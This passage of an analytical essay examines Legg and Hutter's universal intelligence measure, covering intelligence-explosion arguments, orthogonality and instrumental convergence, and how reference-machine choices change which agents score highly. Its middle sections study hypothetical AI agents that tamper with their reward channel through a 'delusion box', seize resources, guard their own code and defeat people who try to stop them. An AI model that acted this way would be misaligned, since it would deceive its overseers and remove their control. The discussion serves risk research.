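Nobody knows how high humans score on Υ, so nobody can say whether a machine is above human level on it. Legg and Hutter thought people might do no better than some machine learning algorithms. If so, a fairly simple program could already be above human level on this measure without being a superintelligence in any ordinary sense. People might instead score close to AIXI, which would leave little room above them. The formula alone isn't enough to determine which possibility is closer to the truth.

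A human score would also depend on who took the test and what help they had. The median adult, the best mathematician and a company with 10,000 employees are different agents. If a person typed whatever a program recommended, the pair would get the program's score. Genewein and colleagues fixed the available technology at 2010 because of this problem, and any human score on the Υ scale would need a similar rule.

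Genewein and colleagues note that agents with similar scores can have very different abilities, as long as neither has the maximum score. A machine with exactly the human score could be far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others, as today's AI systems often are.

### No unit of intelligence

Even if someone could calculate Υ scores, it wouldn't make sense to call one agent twice as intelligent as another because it scored twice as high. Suppose again that the alternation and repetition games are the only environments. The random agent scores 5/1024 and the best possible agent 9/1024, so by this reasoning no agent could be twice as intelligent as one that acts at random. Yet the agent that always alternates would be four times as intelligent as the one that always repeats, although each follows a single fixed rule.

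Adding a third environment with a complexity of 5 bits that gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does would raise every agent's score by 32/1024. The best agent would then score only about 11 percent more than the random agent, down from 80 percent more, although neither agent has changed.

Differences between scores are more meaningful than ratios, because a difference is how much more reward one agent can expect from the lottery than another. The free reward in the third environment doesn't change these differences. But equal differences may not represent equal steps in ability. A gain of 0.01 could come from learning a trivial pattern in a few simple games or from mastering a vast number of complex ones.

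The scale also has a maximum, because no Υ score can exceed 1. If AIXI, the highest-scoring agent, scored 0.7 and a human scored 0.4 (both numbers are invented), no agent could have twice the human score, however much better it was at science or engineering.

### What happens to the intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, intelligent machines design more intelligent ones, which design better ones still. Chalmers, a philosopher, divides the argument for it into stages. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

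Chalmers acknowledges that the argument needs intelligence to be comparable between systems. He begins by assuming, for simplicity, that there is a measure that gives every system a value. He also stipulates that the measure should depend only on behaviour and that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. Υ satisfies all these conditions, so it is an obvious candidate.

The measure fits the rest of Chalmers's argument less well. After he gave a talk, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies objected that one would need a quantitative measure to tell AI from AI+ or AI++. AI+ doesn't require one, because it only requires ranking machines and humans. AI++ does, because it must exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If a mouse scored 0.2 on Υ, the most intelligent human 0.5 and AIXI the maximum of 0.7,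 AI++ would need a score of at least 0.8 and could not exist.

Chalmers also imagines that each generation of machines takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Since each generation works twice as fast as the last, there would be infinitely many generations within four years, and both speed and intelligence would exceed any finite level. He adds that the laws of physics would eventually stop this. If intelligence is measured by Υ, the 10 percent gains would have to end before then, because scores cannot exceed 1. Starting from a score of 0.3, they would take the machines past 1 in the thirteenth generation.

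The measure does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Suppose, for simplicity, that AIXI's score is 1, and that each machine in a series closes half the remaining gap to that score.

| Machine | Υ score | Gain in Υ | Times the distance has halved | 1 divided by the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 0.875 | 0.125 | 3 | 8 |
| Fourth | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 4 | 16 |

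Progress slows when measured by Υ, stays steady when measured by how many times the distance has halved, and accelerates when measured by 1 divided by the distance, which doubles with every machine. All three scales rank the machines in the same order, and Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence gives no reason to prefer one of them. Whether intelligence is "exploding" therefore depends on which scale is chosen.

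Genewein and colleagues describe AI progress as an increase in a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score, but also consider it possible that AI capabilities will grow hyperbolically, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as capabilities increase. Hyperbolic growth approaches infinity in a finite time, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The two statements are compatible only if "capabilities" means something other than Υ, such as the number of tasks a system can do or the economic value of its work.

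In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers, Hutter asks what it could mean for intelligence to explode, distinguishes this from an explosion in speed, and considers whether intelligence has an upper bound. Part of the article concerns digital minds in a virtual world that runs faster and faster. As Genewein and colleagues summarise it, the inhabitants might notice only that the physical world outside seemed to slow down enormously. People outside could see an explosion of activity, while each inhabitant's Υ score stayed the same.

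The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical, arguing in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that there is little reason to expect intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate. Part of his evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvements at tasks such as chess. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

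The chess example also depends on the scale. Under the usual Elo rating system, an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad can fairly reply that anyone who predicts an explosion should say which scale they mean and why growth on that scale matters. His broader doubts about whether progress can continue don't depend on chess ratings.

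Chalmers relies on a similar assumption when he proposes that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He thinks denying this is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. But "proportionate" has no clear meaning without a unit for intelligence. In the table, if design ability doubled with each machine, it would grow in proportion to the last column but much faster than the Υ score.

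He later gives a version of the argument that does not need a general measure. It requires only a particular ability that machines can use to create machines with more of it, along with other important abilities that tend to increase with it. Researchers could then measure something with a natural unit, such as how long a machine takes to complete a particular piece of AI research.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines spending on hardware with improvements in chips and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They also cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. These figures have units, but they measure the growth of AI's inputs and the rising difficulty of some research. Forecasting intelligence from them would also require knowing how much ability each increase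 in computing power adds, and Υ provides no figures for that.

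## What can arguments about AI risk draw from the measure?

Writers on AI risk have mostly used Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition rather than the formula. The definition lets them call a machine capable without specifying its goals. The formula makes this idea precise, but only for agents that pursue whatever reward the environment offers, and it can't show which goals a real system would have.

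### Legg's thesis and the writers who followed

Legg (2008) sets out the measure, Υ, in one chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which Hutter supervised. In the last chapter, he asks whether building intelligent machines is a good idea and warns about those that would score highly on Υ.

Legg tries to show only that nobody can rule such machines out. He treats the brain as a machine with obvious limits. It runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer at the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Wires on a chip were 20 times thinner than nerve fibres and carried signals 4 million times faster. Legg expects that if anyone credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a larger machine would soon follow, and then an intelligence explosion. Humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, so he thinks even a small chance of losing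 that lead is a reason to prepare early.

Legg uses the definition to conclude that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, because "by definition" it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He adds that power "amplifies intention" and is neither good nor evil in itself.

If intelligence means success at achieving goals, then a more intelligent machine is by definition more successful, however it thinks, and nobody can object that intelligence might not bring power. But a sceptic can still ask whether any machine that people could build would meet the definition in a world with human opponents, scarce materials and slow experiments, which the definition doesn't settle.

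Legg also suggests using the measure to evolve an artificial intelligence. Researchers would pick the best agents in each generation with a test based on Υ, starting with trivial problems and adding harder ones. He says nobody knows how well this would work. Such a test would also influence what the agents pursue, because selecting for Υ means selecting agents that collect reward.

By then the theory already had readers among people worried about AI. Legg reports that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed a paper by Hutter among its core readings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its main researcher, preferred to talk about optimisation, as in "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", a chapter in his debate volume with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky measures optimisation power by how small a target an agent can hit. If only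 one possible outcome in 1,024 would suit the agent at least as well as the outcome it brought about, it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. This resembles Legg and Hutter's idea, but the mathematics is different, and the goal belongs to the agent instead of the environment.

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, combined the two approaches in *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He starts with an agent's ability to achieve goals across a range of environments, calls this optimisation power, and divides it by the resources used. He and Anna Salamon had already defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Legg and Hutter had deliberately left out efficiency, but it matters more for risk, because a machine that needs a power station for every decision is easier to contain than one that runs on a laptop.

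Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) stays closer to the original. Ngo rewords Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. "Tasks" is a fair substitute for "environments", since each environment in the formula comes with its own goal. "Cognitive" rules out the misreading that greater physical strength would make an agent more intelligent. In the formula, the agent's body is part of the environment, and the agent only sends the body instructions.

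In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", which he explains as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but he reaches it without their mathematics. He doesn't cite either of them, although his article appeared in the same journal as *Universal Intelligence*.

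None of these arguments uses the weights, Kolmogorov complexity or a reference machine. Even Legg, who helped devise the formula, relies only on the one-sentence definition when he discusses danger. Objections to the technical parts of Υ therefore mostly don't affect the arguments, but the arguments also lack the formula's precision.

### Capability without a named goal

A goal-neutral account of capability lets a risk writer describe what a system could bring about, whatever its purpose, before considering which purposes it might have. The writer can therefore postpone the common question of why a machine would want to harm anyone.

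The formula supports this approach because the goal enters only through the reward, which the environment supplies. The sum includes environments with opposite goals, such as the alternation and repetition games. One simulated factory might reward making paperclips, and another might reward melting them down. An agent must do well in many such environments to score highly, so the score doesn't single out any one goal as the agent's purpose. In principle, someone could establish that one agent scores higher than another without knowing what anyone would use either for.

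The formula gives less weight to goals that take longer to describe, because the program for an environment has to include the rule for giving rewards. Suppose two environments share the same simulated factory, but the reward rule for one adds 10 bits more to the shortest program than the rule for the other. The environment with the longer rule then has about a thousandth of the other's weight. Counting paperclips takes a short rule, while judging whether people are living well would probably take a very long one. An agent could therefore earn nearly all of its score from simple goals and still be very bad at complicated ones.

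The weights in the Legg–Hutter measure determine how much each environment counts. They don't predict what goals AI systems will have, because those goals, whether intended or accidental, depend on how engineers build and train the systems.

### A capable agent with a low score

Suppose a brilliant agent wants only to press "up" as often as possible. In the alternation and repetition games, it behaves exactly like the rigid agent that always repeats the same action, so its partial score is 2/1024, compared with 9/1024 for the simple agent that tries alternating and then adapts. The brilliant agent scores lower because it doesn't care about the reward, even though it may have worked out the rules of both games after three rounds.

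The same problem affects any agent with a fixed aim of its own. A machine whose aim was to calculate the digits of pi would collect reward only where the reward happened to help with that, so it would look incompetent in most of the environments in the sum. Υ therefore ranks agents by how well they collect reward, which matches their general ability only if they are trying to collect it.

Many risk writers worry about a capable machine with its own aims. Such a machine could score lower on Υ than a harmless learning program, so a low score would not be evidence that a machine was safe.

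An obvious repair is to replace the reward with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible history a number for how good it is. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe agents in this more general way. Each of their agents has a utility function u, which gives a history a value (usually between 0 and 1), and a horizon function, which sets how much utility at each future time counts. A reward seeker is the special case in which u simply reads off the latest reward. A modified measure could use the agent's own u:

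Υᵤ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × U(π, μ)

Here U(π, μ) is the expected total utility, according to u, of agent π in environment μ. The horizon function keeps the total finite. If u counts presses of "up", the brilliant agent now gets the highest possible score.

But so does the rigid agent, because it presses "up" just as often. For any fixed way of behaving, someone can write a utility function that gives full marks for behaving in exactly that way. A stone, for example, would be perfect at lying still. A utility function that gives every history the value 1 would make every agent perfect. Yudkowsky's method deals with this last case by giving 0 bits to an agent that likes all outcomes equally. But it still requires someone to know what the agent prefers, which the agent's behaviour alone may not reveal.

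Scores for different utility functions are also hard to compare, just as 60 percent on one exam may show less ability than 50 percent on another. A tester could restore a single scale by asking every agent to serve the same list of utility functions in turn, but the agent that loves "up" would ignore the list and fail again.

A goal-neutral measure can rank agents that accept whatever goal they receive, and someone who knows an agent's own goal can judge how well the agent achieves it. No version of the formula measures the ability of an agent that won't pursue the goal it receives and whose own goal is unknown. Legg's claim about a vast range of goals is best read as a claim about what a machine could achieve if it tried, whereas the formula measures what an agent does achieve when there is a reward for it.

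### Could a capable agent have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a different claim. It holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating pi forever.

He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

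One of Bostrom's arguments draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, an intelligent agent could learn every fact and still want only to calculate digits of pi. Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motivating beliefs, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that the terms "belief" and "desire" don't apply to it.

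Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom can accept this, because such a man could still be excellent at planning.

Taken literally, Υ seems to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, since agents near the top of the scale have to respond to reward in a great many environments and so can't have just any goal. But an agent with a very high score could still behave in almost any way in one complicated world, because no such world has much weight in the score.

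Suppose a high-scoring agent is changed so that, after one particular long history, it stops pursuing reward and instead computes digits of pi as skilfully as possible. The two versions behave identically until that history occurs, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1. The change therefore lowers Υ by at most the probability that the agent would see that history in an environment drawn at random according to the measure's weights. If the history is a detailed record of life on Earth, that probability is surely less than one in a billion, so Υ falls by less than a billionth.

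Risk writers can draw from this a weak version of the orthogonality thesis, that functions from histories to actions exist with almost any combination of score and earthly goal. It doesn't show that anyone could build such an agent, or that an intelligent mind would keep such a goal after thinking about it, which are the points critics of the thesis dispute. The same argument works if the changed agent does nothing on Earth, so a high Υ score doesn't guarantee that an agent would be any good at achieving things here.

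### From possible goals to harmful ones

Even a proof of the orthogonality thesis wouldn't show that AI systems will have harmful goals. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be difficult in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that other writers blur this distinction by defending the modest claim that any goal is possible, then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. This criticism is fair when orthogonality is the only evidence for such a prediction.

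Bostrom's case for danger relies on a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same intermediate goals useful. Most could achieve more if they continued to exist, kept their present goals, became more intelligent, improved their technology and acquired more resources. On this view, even a machine without a hostile goal could be dangerous. A machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would have a use for more computers, and it might treat people as a threat or as a source of material.

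Modest goals might not help either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop.

The strength of this argument depends on the agent's situation. Bostrom notes that unlimited expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources or that faces rivals of similar power. An agent's Υ score doesn't indicate its situation, because the sum includes environments in which seizing resources is rewarded and others in which it is pointless or punished. A capable agent would behave differently in each. Applying the argument to a real system would require knowing what its training had led it to pursue and what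 it could do without being stopped or punished.

### When the reward itself becomes the target

The formula does favour one goal, getting reward. Legg and Hutter meant the reward to stand for success at some task, but an agent may find an easier way to get it. According to a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users wanted. Other writers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains with an electrode.

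Ring and Orseau study the problem using a "delusion box", their name for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which contains the intended task, and the box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step, the agent acts in the inner environment and also gives the box a program to run. The box at first passes all inputs through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them. They assume that the agent has explored enough to consider it quite likely that such a box exists.

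They compare four agents, which differ only in their utility and horizon functions. The first seeks reward. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from working honestly if there is a box. On a scale where full reward is 1, using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest work would earn full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

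P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns half the possible reward, the agent tampers only when it is about 67 percent sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 90 percent, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. A higher reward for the intended task delays the tampering but doesn't prevent it.

The second agent is vulnerable even though its goal is written into its utility function, because Ring and Orseau define the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which the box can fake. The value of success halves with each step, so the agent prefers to reach its goal quickly. If achieving the goal honestly takes 10 actions and faking the evidence takes 5 observations, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1/32 chance that the box exists.

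The third agent wants to predict its observations correctly, so it programs the box to produce something easy to predict. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, has a reason to leave the box alone, because a program it wrote itself can teach it little about the world. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with arguments, which they distinguish from stricter proofs. They argue that an ideal knowledge seeker, which already knows the true environment, will not use the box consistently. They expect a knowledge seeker that has to learn to behave similarly, and conclude that it is the only one of the four learning agents that will not consistently use the box.

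Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that an agent that spent its time feeding itself rewards would be harmless. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the original program is one that always takes the same action, the ideal reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is survival. The box it uses to feed itself rewards already guarantees it full reward, so its only risk is losing the code that operates the box.

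Υ cannot distinguish tampering from success. It treats an environment with a delusion box like any other, provided that the total reward does not exceed 1. An agent that reprograms the box gets a higher value there than one that does the job its designers intended. Legg and Hutter could assume in their mathematics that the agent has no control over the reward, but an engineer has to ensure this with sensors, wires and passwords, which are all part of the world that the agent can act on.

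### Why more evidence may not help

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent could misinterpret what its designers meant by the reward. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

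Suppose people rate a robot's work by typing a number on a keypad. The robot could suppose that its reward depends on how satisfied the people are or on the number the keypad sends. Both hypotheses fit all its past experience, because satisfied people have always typed high numbers. The robot could test them by sending a high number itself while the people were dissatisfied. The reward would arrive, which would support the second hypothesis. Occam's razor might support that hypothesis even before the test, because "the number the keypad sends" probably takes fewer bits to describe than "how satisfied the people are".

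The argument holds only if the agent meets several conditions. It must think of both hypotheses without a strong bias towards the one its designers intended. It must plan far enough ahead for the experiment to seem worthwhile and have some way of reaching the keypad. For the outcome to be catastrophic, it must also be able to defeat anyone who tries to stop it.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports Cohen and colleagues' view that this would lead a sufficiently advanced agent to outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. The reasoning is similar to Bostrom's about the 32 paperclips. An agent that already controlled its reward could still use more energy to reduce the chance of losing it, and no amount of energy would make that chance exactly zero.

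Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways of avoiding the problem and set out their main concerns about each. A myopic agent counts only rewards in the near future, so it has no reason to undertake a long campaign to seize control, but it also has no reason to undertake a long useful project. An agent trained by imitation tries to do what a person would do and has no reward to seize. Quantilization means choosing at random from, say, the best 1 percent of the actions an ordinary operator might take, which makes extreme plans unlikely. A risk-averse agent avoids actions that would turn out badly if it had misunderstood its goal. An agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want by watching how they behave.

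Hutter has also worked on design principles that would remove the incentive to tamper. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend having the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function. Suppose a factory robot earns reward for each part it assembles correctly, and it considers rewriting its reward function to give full marks for doing nothing. Judged by its current function, the result would score zero because the robot would assemble no parts, so the change looks like a bad idea. This doesn't stop the robot from holding a picture of finished parts in front of its camera, which leaves the reward function unchanged but gives it false information. That kind of tampering requires a separate safeguard.

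Bill Hibbard proposes something similar in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. His agents apply their utility function to a model of the world instead of to their raw observations. An agent then gains nothing by faking an observation, because the world in its model stays the same. Hibbard accepts that this works only if the model is accurate, but replies that an agent with a bad model can fail in simpler ways, just as he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

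All these proposals change the agent and leave Υ as it is. They may lower the agent's score, because an agent that refuses to tamper gets less reward wherever tampering would have increased it. The loss in any one complicated world would be tiny, but it means that the highest-scoring agent is not the one its designers would want.

A more basic objection is that real AI systems may not seek reward at all. During training, a reward signal changes a system so that it repeats whatever earned reward before. The trained system might plan to get reward, or it might only have habits and aims that used to earn it. Hear This Idea's interview with Cohen, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, discusses this question. If the objection is right, the arguments about tampering apply only to systems that plan for reward. That would not be very reassuring, because a capable system that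 doesn't pursue reward must pursue something else, and Υ can't measure its ability.

### Two senses of intelligence

Some philosophers think the usual argument for AI risk fails regardless of which goals are likely. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Their forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* explains that together these premises are meant to show that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence.

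Müller and Cannon object that each premise needs a different sense of "intelligence". The first requires general intelligence, and the second only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true.

Müller and Cannon's worry is easiest to see in a machine that plays Go. If it can think only about moves on the board, people can keep control of it. To become dangerous, it would have to think more broadly and notice that it could also win by acquiring more computers or disabling its opponent. But Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can think that broadly couldn't also ask whether winning at Go is worthwhile, so a machine that can escape human control might also be able to reconsider its goals.

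The most direct reply is to use the instrumental sense in both premises. Disabling the opponent is a means to winning, so a sufficiently good planner could think of it without asking whether winning matters. People could lose control of a machine that was only a very good planner if its planning covered enough of the world.

Another reply is that the machine would reflect on its goals but would not give them up. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so a change will usually look like a mistake by its present standards. He recognises exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, and people often let their goals drift, or choose to become parents knowing that it will change what they care about.

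Müller and Cannon could answer that this reply assumes the point in dispute, that reflection is one more calculation of means to ends. Perhaps a mind that fully understood morality would feel moved to act on it. Bostrom responds that a machine could lack this kind of understanding and still plan well enough to be dangerous. Defining terms can't settle which kind of machine people are more likely to build.

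Υ does help answer the charge that the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The measure is general because it covers every computable environment, and purely instrumental because it takes the goal of each environment as given. AIXI gets the highest possible score without ever considering whether the reward is worth having. So a very broad kind of intelligence doesn't, at least in theory, have to include reflection on goals, and a risk writer can use the word in one sense throughout.

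Putting Υ into the argument makes the first premise harder to defend. The premise would then be that humans would lose control of a machine with a very high Υ score, even though such a machine might do nothing useful in any one complicated world, including this one. Bostrom's looser notion of skill at prediction and planning suits the argument better, as long as the planning is done in the actual world, where the machine would have to outwit people.

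## Does the choice of reference machine decide which agents count as intelligent?

The choice of reference machine does decide which agents count as intelligent, unless someone can justify excluding most of the possible machines. An agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can on one reference machine, and AIXI scores close to zero on another. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little among simple machines, but they didn't prove it, and a search for a uniquely natural machine has failed.

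### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Legg and Hutter describe Kolmogorov complexity, K, as nearly independent of the reference machine. They rely on the invariance theorem, which follows from the fact that a fixed translation program lets one universal machine imitate another. If p is the shortest program for some object x on the old machine, the translation program followed by p produces x on the new one. Therefore

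K_new(x) ≤ K_old(x) + c

where c is the length of the translation program in bits. The same c works for every object.

The choice of reference machine matters little for predicting long sequences. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* explains that when a predictor uses Solomonoff's prior on a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine raises that limit by a fixed amount, which matters less as the sequence gets longer.

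The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for Υ, because complexity is an exponent in the weight Υ gives each environment. Switching machines can add c bits to an environment's complexity, which divides its weight by 2^c. If c is 10, an agent that scores 0.7 on one machine is guaranteed only about 0.0007 on the other.

Even 2 bits can reverse a ranking. The alternation and repetition games had invented complexities of 5 and 7 bits. Suppose another machine swaps them:

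| Agent | Alternation 5 bits, repetition 7 | Alternation 7 bits, repetition 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always alternates | 8/1024 | 2/1024 |
| Acts at random | 5/1024 | 5/1024 |
| Always repeats | 2/1024 | 8/1024 |
| Tries alternating, then adapts | 9/1024 | 6/1024 |
| Tries repeating, then adapts | 6/1024 | 9/1024 |

No agent has changed its behaviour, but the alternator, which scored four times as high as the repeater, now scores a quarter as high. The agent that tries alternating first had the highest score and now scores below the rigid repeater.

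The theorem guarantees the order of two agents if their scores are far enough apart. If translating between the two reference machines takes at most 2 bits in either direction, each weight can rise or fall by at most a factor of four. One agent must then score more than 16 times as much as the other to guarantee that their order stays the same. With 10 bits in each direction, the required ratio is about a million. Such large gaps must be rare, since some environments reward every agent whatever it does.

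### What Legg and Hutter claimed in 2007

People who design IQ tests decide which kinds of problem to include and how much each counts, and their culture and theories influence those decisions. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid this by basing the weights in their measure on computation. Every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, which suggests that computation isn't the product of one culture.

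Legg and Hutter concede that they "have not entirely removed the problem", because a different reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by counting its states and symbols. For highly intelligent agents that can deal with many kinds of environment, they expect switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect. They add that the ranking of their simple sample agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

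The table partly supports their expectation. After the swap, the agent that tries alternating and then adapts loses a third of its score, while the rigid alternator loses three-quarters. The score of an agent that can learn either rule depends less on which rule the machine gives more weight to. But this is only a tendency, and the ranking in the table still changes after the swap.

In the same list of properties, Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". This is consistent with their concession only if "subjective" has a narrow meaning. Elsewhere they explain that an objective test should not appeal to assessments such as the opinions of human judges. Once the machine is fixed, Υ does not depend on a judge's opinion. But someone still has to choose the machine, and that choice has much the same effect as choosing the questions in an IQ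 test.

### A machine built around one environment

Hibbard showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that the measure can be unbiased only if the choice of reference machine is restricted in some way. He proved that, for any environment, there is a universal machine on which that environment determines almost the whole score.

The construction starts with an ordinary machine and a favourite environment, μ. The new machine treats programs in three ways:

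- The one-bit program "1" runs μ.
- A program that starts with between 1 and n zeros and then a 1 never finishes.
- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros makes the machine run the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run every program of the old one. But μ now has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2, while all other environments have a combined weight of less than 2^(−n). An agent's score is therefore half its value in μ, plus a contribution of less than 2^(−n) from all other environments.

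Suppose μ is chess, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and n is 10. If Deep Blue wins 90 percent of its games, it scores between 0.45 and 0.451. An agent that wins 10 percent can't score above 0.051, however well it does in every other environment. On this machine, Deep Blue would be one of the most intelligent existing agents, although Legg and Hutter gave it as their example of an agent with a very low score.

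In a longer version of the paper, Hibbard (2008) applied the same method to AIXI. For any fixed number of rounds, AIXI could face only finitely many histories, so a finite table can list its action in each. An environment containing this table can give AIXI no reward in those rounds and give some other agent the full reward. If most of the reward is available in those rounds, and the reference machine is built to favor that environment, the other agent can outscore AIXI. This is consistent with AIXI's optimality, which is guaranteed only on the reference machine used to define AIXI.

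### Machines on which AIXI fails

With Jan Leike, Hutter later took this criticism of his own theory further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which describes its results as "entirely negative". The paper uses a slightly different version of the measure. This version includes more environments, including some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below and some that may stop responding. It also allows a reward of up to 1 in every round and uses an explicit discount, scaled so that an agent's value still lies between 0 and 1.

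The first construction makes all agents equally intelligent if only the first m rounds count. Suppose the agent has two actions, up and down. Every program on the new machine begins with a key of m bits, one for each round. If a round's bit is 1, the machine reverses the agent's action before passing it to the environment; otherwise it passes the action on unchanged.

All keys are the same length, so they have the same weight. With three rounds there are eight keys, which turn up-down-up into each of the eight possible sequences exactly once, and do the same to up-up-up. Averaged over the keys, the environments therefore respond to the alternator exactly as they respond to the repeater. They also respond to AIXI in the same way, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any action.

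Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and because a longer agent lifetime would require a different machine. The 2007 formula has no fixed lifetime, so this result doesn't apply to it directly.

The second construction, the "dogmatic prior", makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy. It adds an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. This environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture gets ε/2, where ε is a small number.

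Experience can't correct AIXI's belief in the threat, because the threatening environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions as long as AIXI obeys. AIXI's belief in the mixture therefore stays at ε/(1 + ε), and AIXI can expect to earn no more than that from disobeying. If ε is 0.01, this limit is about 0.0099, so AIXI will obey for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01, even if disobeying would in fact earn 1.

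In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. AIXI would follow the policy and average a third of the possible reward, while an agent that guessed at random would average half.

The third construction uses an environment in which the first action leads either to heaven, a reward of 1 forever, or to hell, a reward of 0 forever. Let a₁ be the first action that AIXI takes when it uses an ordinary machine. In this environment, a₁ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. The new prior gives the environment a weight of 1 − ε and the usual mixture a weight of ε.

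With ε = 0.001, AIXI gets nothing from the heaven-and-hell environment, so it scores at most 0.001 on the mixture. Any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, even if it copies AIXI's rule for every later decision. If there are only two actions, an agent that chooses at random scores about 0.5, at least 499 times AIXI's score.

The dogmatic prior also implies that any computable policy can come as close as one likes to the highest score. Because of the discount, only a limited number of early rounds matter much. If ε is small enough, AIXI follows the chosen policy throughout those rounds. AIXI has the highest score on that machine, so the policy it copies must score almost as much. The policy could be to do nothing at all. (The highest score may itself be low, because every agent that disobeys is heavily punished.)

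Conversely, the same method can make AIXI score badly. If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy, its score on an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest any agent could get. So knowing that an agent is "an AIXI" isn't enough to tell whether it is any good.

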